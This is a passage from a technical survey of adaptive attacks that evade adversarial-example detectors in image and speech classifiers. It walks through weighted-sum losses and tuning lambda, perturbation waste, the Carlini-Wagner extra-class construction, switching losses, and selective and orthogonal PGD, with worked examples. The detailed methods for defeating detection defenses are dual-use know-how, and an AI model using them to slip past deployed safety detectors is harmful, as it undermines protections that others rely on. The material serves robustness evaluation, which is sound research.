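where $L(x', t)$ is the classifier's loss for the chosen class, $g(x')$ is the detector's score, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives baseline PGD. With a very large $\lambda$, the classifier's loss hardly matters, and the attack can end on an image that passes the detector and still gets the correct label.

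This simple loss can be enough to break a detector. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, used it against the honeypot defense. That defense compares the network's internal values on an image with a stored signature and rejects the image if they are too similar. Carlini ran 100 steps of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss combined with $\lambda$ times the similarity, at a budget of 8/255. The detector's AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than random guessing. The defense's developers had used the same form of loss in their own adaptive attack and claimed an AUC of 0.76 against the strongest attacks they tried, even with a budget 6.3 times as large. Carlini could not explain why their version had failed. A failed attack with a weighted-sum loss is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust, since a second team may succeed with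 the same formula.

### Finding λ

Carlini settled on $\lambda = 8$ by manual binary search, after finding that 5 was too small and 10 too large. After each run, the evaluator checks which condition failed. If the classifier is wrong but the detector rejects the image, $\lambda$ should go up. If the detector accepts the image but the classifier is still right, $\lambda$ should go down. Once one value is too small and another too large, the evaluator tries a value between them and repeats. If both conditions fail, the result doesn't show whether to raise or lower $\lambda$, and the problem may be the gradients or the number of steps.

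The usable range of $\lambda$ can be narrow. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares values as close together as 0.25 and 0.27. With 0.27, an iterative white-box attack reduced accuracy to 26.4%, and the detector caught only 27.1%. If both figures are shares of all the attacked images, at least 46.5% of those images fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

The right value of $\lambda$ also differs between images. *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021) makes this point about a related loss, whose second term measures visible distortion instead of a detector's score. The attack can penalize distortion heavily when an image is easy to misclassify but needs a lighter penalty when it is difficult, so the method adjusts $\lambda$ automatically for each image. An evaluator attacking a detector can do the same by running the binary search separately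 on every image, which requires several attacks per image.

Other evaluations try a fixed list of weights. If none of them works, the detector may be robust, or the loss may be unsuitable. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) tested both a weighted sum and an attack that alternates between the two losses. After five rounds of training against the alternating attack, the detector caught 95.74% of those attacks and, at every weight below the maximum, over 98% of the weighted-sum attacks. The weighted sum was the weaker attack here, and changing the weight did not make it as strong as the alternating attack.

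### Unequal gradients

The two terms can have gradients of very different sizes, in which case the larger gradient determines almost every step. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of $\nabla L + \lambda \nabla g$. If the classifier's gradient at one pixel is 0.4 and the detector's is −0.002, then with $\lambda = 1$ the sum is 0.398, and the pixel moves exactly as it would without the detector. The detector changes the direction only when $\lambda$ exceeds 200. If most pixels are like this one, values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 all give nearly the same attack, and an evaluator who tries only those values may wrongly conclude that the detector can't be evaded.

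One remedy is to choose losses whose gradients stay within a limited range. Carlini and Wagner had this problem in their $\ell_2$ attack, which minimizes the size of the change to the input plus a constant $c$ times a classifier loss. The best $c$ is roughly one divided by the size of the loss's gradient. Probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single $c$ works throughout for a loss based on them. Logits usually vary by only one order of magnitude, so the attack uses them instead.

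Another remedy is to rescale the gradients before adding them. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed a detector that reads a classifier's internal layers, along with an attack on it. The attack takes the sign of each gradient first and then adds the signs:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_i + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}})\big]\Big)$$

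Here $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the true label and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial". The attack raises both, and $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, has the same role as $\lambda$. Where the signs agree, a pixel moves by the full step $\alpha$. Where they disagree and $\sigma$ is below 0.5, the detector's term shortens the step to $(1 - 2\sigma)\alpha$, but the pixel still moves in the direction that raises $J_{\text{cls}}$.

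This update must not go through the sign operation in standard $\ell_\infty$ PGD code, because taking the sign would remove the difference between slow and fast pixels. For any $\sigma$ below 0.5, the attack would then be plain PGD on the classifier alone.

Metzen and colleagues tried eleven values of $\sigma$ on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. They found small steps of 0.25 essential. At $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%, and the detector did little better than chance at telling successful attacks from clean images. Training the detector against this attack raised its accuracy above 70% for every value of $\sigma$.

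A detector with several scores has the same difficulty within the detector term. *A Few Large Shifts* uses two scores. Its adaptive attack rescales them by their quantiles and combines them, so that one $\lambda$ can weight both. Rescaling puts the scores on a common scale but doesn't guarantee gradients of similar size.

Even a well-chosen $\lambda$ may suit only part of an attack. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is again a scaled margin-loss gradient, and for a targeted attack the factor is $1 - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. Suppose that the margin-loss gradient has size 1 and the detector's has size 0.1 throughout. When $p_t$ is 1%, the two terms balance at $\lambda = 9.9$. When it reaches 99%, they balance at $\lambda = 0.1$. A value that balances the terms early in the attack would therefore let the detector term dominate later. Bryniarski and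 colleagues conclude that in the worst case no single value works throughout, and the attack would have to change $\lambda$ as it runs.

### Perturbation waste

A weighted sum also keeps rewarding progress on a condition that the image already meets. Bryniarski and colleagues call the result perturbation waste. If an attack succeeds when $c_1(x') \le 0$ and $c_2(x') \le 0$, an image has perturbation waste when, for some margin $m > 0$,

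$$c_1(x') < -m \quad\text{but}\quad c_2(x') > 0,$$

or the same with the conditions exchanged. The image has gone well past what one condition requires while failing the other. Each pixel can move only a limited distance, and a pixel that has moved to raise the classifier's confidence from 99% to 99.99% may be the one that had to move the other way to satisfy the detector.

An example with one number in place of an image shows how far this can go. Let the perturbation $\delta$ lie between −1 and 1, with the clean input at 0. The classifier gets the input wrong when $\delta$ is at least 0.5, and the detector flags it when $\delta$ is at least 0.8. Every $\delta$ from 0.5 up to, but not including, 0.8 is a successful attack. The natural losses are $0.5 - \delta$ for the classifier and $\delta - 0.8$ for the detector, and their weighted sum is

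$$(0.5 - \delta) + \lambda(\delta - 0.8) = (\lambda - 1)\,\delta + 0.5 - 0.8\lambda.$$

This is a straight line with slope $\lambda - 1$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the line slopes down to the right and the attack ends at $\delta = 1$, where the classifier is wrong but the detector flags the input. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the attack ends at $\delta = -1$, where the detector accepts the input but the classifier is right. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the line is flat and the attack stays where it started. No $\lambda$ moves the attack from the clean input to a successful endpoint. A binary search over $\lambda$ would converge to 1 and never succeed, although almost a third of the positive range of $\delta$ consists of successful attacks.

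The attack may still produce a successful image before it goes too far. With $\lambda$ below 1 and steps of 0.1, it visits 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, all of which succeed. An evaluator who checks every iterate would find these, but one who checks only the last image would report a failure. Steps of 0.4 would skip the successful range, going straight from 0.4 to 0.8. With a real image, the attack may also never reach the successful region, because the detector may start to reject the image before the classifier gets it wrong.

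The cure is to stop counting a condition once the input meets it, which means clipping each term at zero:

$$\max(0.5 - \delta,\, 0) + \lambda \max(\delta - 0.8,\, 0)$$

The first term pushes $\delta$ up only when it is below 0.5, and the second pushes it down only when it is above 0.8. Between these values the loss is zero and the attack stops. Any positive $\lambda$ now works, except that at exactly 0.8 the loss is zero but the detector still flags the input. Starting the detector's penalty at 0.75 instead of 0.8 avoids this.

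The example is unusually unfavorable to a weighted sum because both of its original terms are linear. Suppose the classifier's loss is instead the cross-entropy for a target class whose logit leads by $10(\delta - 0.5)$. The slope of this loss flattens as the target becomes more probable, so any $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 5 gives a successful endpoint. But if another image had a detector score 20 times as steep, the values that work for it would run from about 0.02 to 0.25, and no single $\lambda$ would work for both images. Curvature helps explain why a weighted sum can work, as it did on the honeypot defense, and why it needs so much tuning.

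Even with clipping, $\lambda$ still matters when an image fails both conditions, because both terms are active and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The attack can also get stuck where satisfying one condition breaks the other. Another way to avoid wasting effort on a condition the image already meets is to switch between the two losses, depending on which condition still fails.

### Treating "adversarial" as one more class

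Clipping needs a loss that reaches zero when the attack succeeds, and cross-entropy never does. Carlini and Wagner use a targeted version of the margin loss:

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z(x')_i - z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The loss stops falling once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the target's logit only has to be the largest, while a larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident wrong answer.

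They extended this loss to detectors by building the detector into the classifier. The extra-class defense by Grosse and colleagues already had that form, but a similar scheme by Gong and colleagues uses a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Let $d(x)$ be that network's logit, positive when it flags the image. For a classifier with $K$ classes, Carlini and Wagner define a combined function with $K + 1$ outputs:

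$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le K \\[2pt] (d(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j z(x)_j & \text{if } i = K+1 \end{cases}$$

The last output of $G$ is an artificial "adversarial" class. Suppose there are two ordinary classes with logits 4 and 1. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the third output is $1.5 \times 4 = 6$, and $G$ predicts the adversarial class. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the third output is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, and $G$ predicts the first class. So if $G$ assigns an image to an ordinary class, the image has passed the detector and the classifier gives it the same class.

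The attack can now treat $G$ as an ordinary network. Suppose the target is the second class, whose logit is 1. When the detector's logit is 0.5, the target's strongest rival is the adversarial class, with a logit of 6, so minimizing the loss narrows the gap between those two. When the detector's logit falls to −0.5, the strongest rival is the first class, with a logit of 4, so minimizing the loss narrows the gap between the classifier's logits for the first and second classes. Because the maximum in the formula selects the larger obstacle, the attack needs no separate $\lambda$ to balance the classifier and the detector. It still needs the constant $c$, which weighs success against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner designed $G$ to be mostly linear so that a suitable $c$ would exist.

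The formula works only when the largest class logit is positive. Suppose the class logits are −1 and −4. A detector logit of 0.5 then gives the adversarial class a logit of $1.5 \times (-1) = -1.5$, which is below −1, so the combined classifier doesn't choose that class even though the detector flags the image. A detector logit of −0.5 gives it a logit of −0.5, so the combined classifier chooses it even though the detector accepts the image. Adding a large enough constant to all the class logits fixes this without changing any of the original classifier's predictions, but it also changes the detector's weight in the loss, because the largest class logit multiplies the detector's output. Using $d(x) + \max_j z(x)_j$ as the last output would work for logits of either sign.

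Gong and colleagues' detector caught 98% of attacks aimed only at the classifier on MNIST, but the attack using $G$ succeeded every time. Its mean $\ell_2$ distance was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose by less than 5%. The attack also defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10. The mean distance rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but Carlini and Wagner could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye. They had trained this detector on adversarial examples generated in advance, so their result doesn't cover the version trained against an adaptive attack.

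The same construction handles several detectors at once. *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018) combines the detectors of Gong et al., Metzen et al. and Feinman et al. into a system that rejects an image if any one of them flags it. The attack replaces $d(x)$ with the largest of the three detector logits, which is negative only when all three detectors accept the image. The mean distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but the perturbations were still too small to see.

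The combination added so little partly because the detectors share weaknesses. Feinman's detector missed 96% of the images built to evade Gong's alone and 92% of those built to evade Metzen's. Images built to evade Feinman's passed Gong's only 21% of the time and Metzen's 18%. On CIFAR-10, Feinman's detector adds almost nothing to either of the others.

### A clipped density term, in two phases

Feinman and colleagues' detector measures how typical an image's internal representation is for its predicted class. It takes the values $h(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer and compares them with those of the training images $X_t$ that have the same label:

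$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The method is called kernel density estimation, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. (The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper lacks the minus sign, so as written it would count distant images most.) The detector rejects an image whose density is below a threshold.

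On CIFAR-10, an adaptive attack was hardly necessary, because the nearest adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time. On MNIST, the detector did catch attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second clipped term:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

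where $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The logarithm keeps very small densities on a manageable scale. The term reaches zero when the image is more typical than half the training set, and going further earns nothing.

They ran the attack in two phases. The first left out the detector and found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually flagged. The second started from that image and minimized the full loss. They could therefore use one value of $c$ to search for a wrong label and another to search for a typical representation. To save time, they began the second phase by estimating the density from only 100 random training images.

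The resulting images evaded the detector, but the mean distance on MNIST rose 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, and people could begin to notice the change. Part of this increase may come from the choice of $m$, which required the images to be more typical than half the training images. That is much stricter than passing a detector that rejects 5% of clean images, so a looser target would probably have needed smaller changes.

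### When the combined classifier fails

Feinman and colleagues also proposed a second detector, which uses dropout, the random switching off of parts of a network. It runs the image through the network $n$ times with different random choices and measures how much the probability vectors $p_r(x)$ vary:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \lVert p_r(x)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} p_r(x)\Big\rVert_2^2$$

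$U$ is zero if all the runs agree exactly, and the detector rejects an image when $U$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs. The detector caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacks were not designed to evade it.

They first tried $G$ again, with $(1 + U(x) - \tau)\cdot\max_j z(x)_j$ as the adversarial class. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They attribute this to $U$ depending on probabilities while the rest of the loss uses logits, so that no constant $c$ works for the whole attack.

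The softmax function makes the mismatch large. With two classes, the slope of a probability with respect to the gap between the logits is $p(1-p)$. This slope falls from about 0.1 when the gap is 2 to about 0.00005 when the gap is 10, a drop of more than 2,000 times. A confident network therefore gives almost no gradient for reducing $U$, even if its rare disagreements are enough for the detector to reject the input.

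Another weakness of the formula is that the loss can't reward a safer margin against this detector. $U$ can't be negative, so with a typical threshold of 0.02, the adversarial class always scores at least 98% of the largest logit. If the largest logit is 10, the winning class can lead the adversarial class by at most 0.2, however stable the image is.

Carlini and Wagner dropped the uncertainty term and gave the attack a different goal. They sampled several fixed networks, each with its own random dropout choices, and added their margin losses:

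$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

Here $\ell_{Z_j}$ is the targeted margin loss computed from the logits $Z_j$ of the $j$-th sampled network. (They call this an average, though it differs from one by a constant factor, which $c$ absorbs.) If enough sampled networks assign the input to the target class, the randomized network will probably do so too, and its predictions will vary little. This is similar to EOT's averaging over random choices, but here it also serves to evade the detector.

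Agreement on the label doesn't guarantee a low $U$. If half the runs gave the target class a probability of 60% and the other half 95%, with the rest going to one other class, all the runs would agree on the label but $U$ would be about 0.06, three times the threshold. The new loss still fooled the defense 98% of the time, with a mean distance of 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the mean distance was 1.1, about five times the undefended figure, though people still couldn't see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. The detector had looked much stronger when $G$ failed, and they found the better loss only by asking why that first attack had failed.

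### Two terms that agree on a target

The two parts of a loss can also conflict because the target of one changes during the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found this with a speech-recognition detector that relies on "temporal dependency", the consistency of a recording's transcription over time. The detector transcribes the whole recording and, separately, its opening part, then checks whether the transcript of the opening matches the beginning of the full transcript. Adversarial audio often fails this check because the altered transcription depends on the whole recording.

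To succeed, an attack must make the system transcribe the full recording as a chosen phrase $t$, and the opening part as the beginning of that phrase. The loss of Tramèr and colleagues has one term for each:

$$L(x') = L\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\, t_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

Here $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the opening part of the audio, and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the start of $t$, cut to the same number of characters as the system's current transcription of $x'_{\text{pre}}$.

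A loss that copied the detector more literally would compare the opening part with the current transcription of the full recording, $f(x')$. But early in the attack, that transcription is still the original sentence or a meaningless mixture, so the second term would push the opening toward text that the first term is meant to remove. Taking both targets from $t$ avoids this conflict, because the full transcription will equal $t$ if the attack succeeds.

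The detector's original evaluation included an attack with almost the same loss. Tramèr and colleagues first suspected a problem with its weighting, because it used a single $\lambda$ for both transcription terms and they would have expected one for each. They kept the single $\lambda$, planning to add a second only if necessary, and the attack worked without it. Both terms measure the same kind of error in the same network, which probably kept their gradients similar in size.

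The original attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. This was stronger evidence of a fault in the attack, because an attacker who can replace the audio entirely should always succeed eventually. The attack's code was not public, and Tramèr and colleagues could not confirm the cause.

Their own attack tightened the distortion limit each time it produced both the target phrase and an exact match for the opening part. The hardest version of the defense chooses the length of the opening part at random, so they attacked lengths of 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once. The result also held for lengths in between. The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector on every recording. The median $\ell_\infty$ distortion was 46, on a scale of 65,536 possible values, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

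## Losses that switch between the classifier and the detector

A switching loss targets the classifier or the detector, whichever the current image has not yet fooled. It never adds the two terms, so the attack needs no $\lambda$, and a term with a small gradient still gets full-sized steps when the loss switches to it. Switching also limits perturbation waste, but it still matters which detector score the loss raises and when it switches. For example, a defense with a separate detector for each class kept some accuracy against its developers' switching loss, but a better switching loss removed most of that accuracy.

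### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train $K$ detectors $h_1, \dots, h_K$ for a problem with $K$ classes. Detector $h_k$ learns to tell clean images of class $k$ from images of other classes that an attacker has perturbed to pass as class $k$. Its training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin \text{class } k}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(h_k(x+\delta),\, 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{class } k}\Big[\ell\big(h_k(x),\, 1\big)\Big]$$

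where $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy, the label 1 means "clean", and PGD finds the worst $\delta$. The training is asymmetrical because it perturbs only the images from other classes. Strictly, $\delta$ should also have to make the classifier answer $k$, since otherwise the system would never consult detector $k$. Yin and colleagues drop that requirement, which gives the attacker in training more freedom than a real one has.

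A high score from $h_k$ means that the image looks clean, the reverse of the score $g$ used so far. The defense comes in two forms:

- The integrated classifier uses an ordinary classifier $f$ to predict a class and rejects the image if that class's detector scores below a threshold $\tau$.
- The generative classifier has no separate $f$. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is below $\tau$.

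The defense looked strong. On MNIST, the integrated form detected every attack aimed at the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack on a single detector from 20 steps to 500 lowered one detector's AUC only from 0.922 to 0.920 and another's from 0.953 to 0.950. The mean $\ell_2$ distance needed to evade the generative form was 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner had not completely broken. Tramèr and colleagues write that they initially expected the defense to resist their attacks too.

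Yin and colleagues first tried the previous section's combined classifier, which treats "adversarial" as one more class. The attack got stuck, with the largest wrong-class logit repeatedly changing sign while the best wrong-class detector score stayed far below zero.

The formula for the extra class probably explains this. Suppose the best wrong-class detector score is −20 and the classifier's largest logit is 5. The adversarial class then has a logit of $(20 + 1) \times 5 = 105$. Raising the detector score by 1 lowers this to 100, but lowering the largest class logit by 1 lowers it to 84, so the attack mostly lowers the class logit. As that logit approaches zero, the detector's gradient vanishes. Below zero, the adversarial class no longer has the highest logit, and the detector drops out of the loss. The rest of the loss can then push the wrong-class logit back above zero, which restarts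 the cycle.

### A loss that improves while the attack fails

Yin and colleagues replaced the combined classifier with a switching loss. For an image with true label $y$, the attack raises

$$L(x') = \begin{cases} \max_{i \ne y} z(x')_i - z(x')_y & \text{if } f(x') = y \\[2pt] \max_{i \ne y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The attack raises the margin loss while the classifier is right, and raises the highest score among the wrong-class detectors once the classifier is wrong. This was the most effective attack found against the integrated form.

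This loss can fail because the highest-scoring detector may not be the one for the class that the classifier predicts. Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a cat as a dog, the dog detector scores it −6, the deer detector scores it −2, and the threshold is 0. Optimizing the loss raises the deer score, because it is the higher of the two. If the attack raises that score to 3, the loss improves by 5, but the system still rejects the image because it uses the dog detector's score.

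Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value (or a lower one, if the attack minimizes the loss) always means a stronger attack. A simple test is to imagine an optimizer that always finds the best possible value of the loss. If the resulting image could still fail as an attack, the loss is inconsistent. This problem is separate from gradient masking, which prevents the optimizer from reaching the best value. More steps, more restarts and better gradients don't fix an inconsistent loss, because even its best value may not give a successful attack.

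The original attack on the generative form fails the same test. It raised $\max_{i \ne y} h_i(x')$ throughout, with no switch. Suppose the true class's detector scores 4 and the highest score among the wrong classes is 1. Adding 5 to every score raises the loss from 1 to 6, but the true class still leads by 3, so the prediction doesn't change.

An obvious repair for the integrated form is to raise the score of the detector that the system will actually consult:

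$$L(x') = \begin{cases} \max_{i \ne y} z(x')_i - z(x')_y & \text{if } f(x') = y \\[2pt] h_{f(x')}(x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, this loss raises the dog detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues considered this version but disliked it, because the attack still loses progress whenever the prediction changes from one wrong class to another. The attack might raise the dog score from −6 to −1, and the next step could then change the prediction to "deer". It would then have to start raising the deer detector's score, after using much of its budget on the dog detector. The gradient doesn't account for this change because it treats the predicted class as fixed.

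This loss can also steer the attack toward a poor choice of class. While the classifier is still right, the attack moves toward whichever wrong class is easiest to make the classifier predict, and that class may have the strictest detector.

### Fixing the target

Tramèr and colleagues chose the wrong class $t$ in advance and kept it for the whole run:

$$m_t(x') = z(x')_t - \max_{i \ne t} z(x')_i, \qquad L(x', t) = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') < \kappa \\[2pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

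The attack raises the target's margin $m_t$ until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, and then raises the target's detector score. If a later step pushes the margin back below $\kappa$, the attack goes back to raising the margin. It never optimizes against a detector that the system won't use, and its target stays the same when the prediction changes.

The constant $\kappa$ is small and positive. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack would switch to the detector as soon as the target class scored highest, and the next step could lose the target label again. A large $\kappa$ would waste budget, because the defense does not use the classifier's confidence.

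When the target is fixed, an unlucky choice of $t$ may be hard to reach. The multi-targeted attack addresses this by running a targeted attack once for each wrong class and keeping the best result. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeds on an image if any of the nine runs does, so its success rate is at least as high as the rate for a randomly chosen target. The number of runs grows with the number of classes, so with 1,000 classes an evaluator would probably have to limit the attack to the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

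Code that uses this loss should not choose the best image by its loss value. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the threshold $\tau$ is −2. An image with a margin of 0.05 has a loss of 0.05, even if its detector score is −8 and the system rejects it. An image with a margin above 0.1 and a detector score of −1 is a successful attack, but its loss is −1. A program that keeps the image with the highest loss would discard the successful image. So even this loss, read literally, isn't consistent across the switch. Subtracting a large constant from the first line of the formula would fix the inconsistency without changing any gradient. It is simpler to test each image against the real defense and, among those that the classifier assigns to $t$, keep the one with the best detector score.

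For the generative classifier, the same construction works with the detector scores alone:

$$m_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \ne t} h_i(x')$$

The attack first makes the target's detector score highest by a margin of $\kappa$, then keeps raising its score so that the system doesn't reject the image.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released CIFAR-10 detectors with a budget of 8/255. With the false positive rate at 5%, robust accuracy fell as follows:

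| | Original attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Generative classifier | 55% | 37% |

Yin and colleagues count an attacked image as an error only if the system both misclassifies and accepts it, so a rejected attack counts in the defense's favor. Tramèr and colleagues compare their figures directly with the original ones, so both columns should follow the same rule.

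The new CIFAR-10 attack used a different loss but also took up to 900 steps, compared with 20 for the original. The extra steps alone probably explain little of the drop, since single detectors had barely weakened under 500 steps, but running the original loss for 900 steps would have settled the question. Further steps and restarts with the new loss gained only about one more percentage point.

The generative classifier's result is poor for the defense, because in Yin and colleagues' own test, the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has ordinary adversarial training and no detector, kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the cause is that training teaches the wrong-class detectors to give perturbed images a low score but never teaches the true class's detector to give them a high one. An attacker can therefore change the generative classifier's prediction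 partly by lowering the true class's score.

### Selective PGD

Bryniarski and colleagues give a switching loss for any detector with a usable gradient. With $g$ as the detector's suspicion score, so that lower is better for the attacker, the attack minimizes

$$L(x', t)\cdot \mathbb{1}[f(x') \ne t] \;+\; g(x') \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(x') = t]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is always absent. In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2022, Bryniarski and colleagues call this selective projected gradient descent. As an update rule it is very short:

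```
x' = starting point within ε of x
repeat N times:
    if f(x') ≠ t:  d = gradient of L(x', t)
    else:          d = gradient of g(x')
    x' = Π(x' − α · step(d))
    if f(x') = t and g(x') is the lowest so far:  save x'
the attack succeeds if the saved image has g(x') ≤ φ
```

Here `step` depends on the norm and is usually the sign function under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The rule keeps lowering $g$ even after the image has passed the detector, which is harmless because both conditions already hold. It also means that one run works for every threshold. An evaluator who saves the image with the lowest detector score can compute SR@5, SR@50 and the whole ROC curve from the same images.

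This is the fixed-target loss with $\kappa$ set to zero, except that it uses cross-entropy. Only one gradient sets the direction of each step, so unequal gradients are no longer a problem.

Other papers use the same name for a different formula. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, train detectors against these attacks to make them more robust. They write the loss with two independent indicators, one for "the classifier is still right" and one for "the detector still objects". The two formulas behave differently in two of the four possible situations:

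| Classifier | Detector | Bryniarski and colleagues | Lapid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| not fooled | accepts | classifier loss | classifier loss |
| not fooled | rejects | classifier loss | both losses, added |
| fooled | rejects | detector loss | detector loss |
| fooled | accepts | detector loss | nothing |

When the image fails both conditions, Lapid and colleagues' printed formula is a weighted sum with $\lambda = 1$, and the larger gradient can again outweigh the smaller. The formula is therefore closer to the clipped sum of the previous section than to a switching loss. Two papers that both report results for "selective PGD" may have run different attacks.

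### Orthogonal PGD

Each step of Selective PGD uses the gradient of either the classifier loss or the detector loss, without accounting for the step's effect on the other. Bryniarski and colleagues observe that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step towards fooling the classifier undoes progress on evading the detector. Orthogonal PGD removes from each step the part that would affect the other loss.

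Write $a$ for the gradient of the classifier's loss and $b$ for the gradient of the detector's. The update directions are

$$d = \begin{cases} a - \dfrac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b & \text{if } f(x') \ne t \\[10pt] b - \dfrac{a \cdot b}{a \cdot a}\, a & \text{if } f(x') = t \end{cases}$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the dot product, the sum over all pixels of the products of the two gradients. The upper direction satisfies $d \cdot b = 0$, so a small step along it changes the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's alone. The lower one does the reverse. In the pseudocode, these two formulas replace the two assignments to `d`. The attack now needs both gradients at every step, whereas selective PGD needs only one.

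The preprint's formula for the upper direction, $\nabla L - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L} \nabla g$, is easy to misread. The notation $\mathrm{proj}_u v$ usually means the projection of $v$ onto $u$, which would make the direction a multiple of $\nabla L$ and so generally not orthogonal to $\nabla g$. The accompanying text states that the direction should be orthogonal to $\nabla g$, which requires $\mathrm{proj}_u v$ to mean the projection of $u$ onto $v$.

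Code that follows the usual convention would contain a fault that is hard to notice, because with sign steps it would usually reproduce selective PGD exactly. But when $a \cdot b$ is larger than $a \cdot a$, the multiple is negative, and the attack would move away from the target class.

A two-pixel example makes the difference concrete. Let $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (-2, 1)$, so that $a \cdot b = -5$ and $b \cdot b = 5$. The projected gradient is

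$$d = (3, 1) - \frac{-5}{5}(-2, 1) = (1, 2)$$

and $d \cdot b = -2 + 2 = 0$. The attack moves against the gradient, so a small step is $-\alpha d$. To first order, the step lowers the classifier's loss by $\alpha\,(a \cdot d) = 5\alpha$ and leaves the detector's loss unchanged. An unprojected step, $-\alpha a$, would lower the classifier's loss by $10\alpha$ but raise the detector's by $5\alpha$. Under the usual reading of "proj", the formula would give $(4.5, 1.5)$, which is just $a$ made longer.

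Taking signs after the projection breaks the orthogonality. The sign of $(1, 2)$ is $(1, 1)$, and $(1, 1) \cdot (-2, 1) = -1$, so the step raises the detector's loss by $\alpha$. The projection makes no difference to the step in this example, because the sign of the original gradient $(3, 1)$ is also $(1, 1)$. With sign steps, orthogonal PGD differs from selective PGD only at pixels where the projection changes the gradient's sign.

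Bryniarski and colleagues write the PGD step with the raw gradient, not its sign. Most $\ell_\infty$ code uses the sign, so anyone who reuses their released code, or adds the projection to an existing attack, should check whether the code takes the sign of the projected gradient before updating the pixels.

Dividing $d$ by its largest entry keeps it exactly orthogonal to $b$ and still moves one pixel by a full $\alpha$. Here the result is $(0.5, 1)$, but in a real image most pixels would move by much less than $\alpha$. To keep full-sized steps, an evaluator can use $\mathrm{sign}(a - \mu b)$ and search for the $\mu$ that brings its dot product with $b$ closest to zero. That dot product never increases as $\mu$ rises, so a binary search finds the right value. In the two-pixel example, no choice of signs makes the dot product zero, but with thousands of pixels it can come very close.

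Clipping to the budget also interferes with the projection. If the second pixel in the example is already at the edge of its range, only the first one moves, and the detector's loss rises by $2\alpha$. Excluding such pixels before computing the projection avoids this.

### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on the honeypot defense and two other CIFAR-10 detectors. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognize adversarial images from the internal values of the classifier's dense layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector runs each image through the classifier and through a second version with an added wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail. It flags images on which the two disagree. Bryniarski and colleagues also attacked the SPAM-feature detector on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using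 the differentiable approximation described earlier. They ran only orthogonal PGD on this detector because it could process just one image per second.

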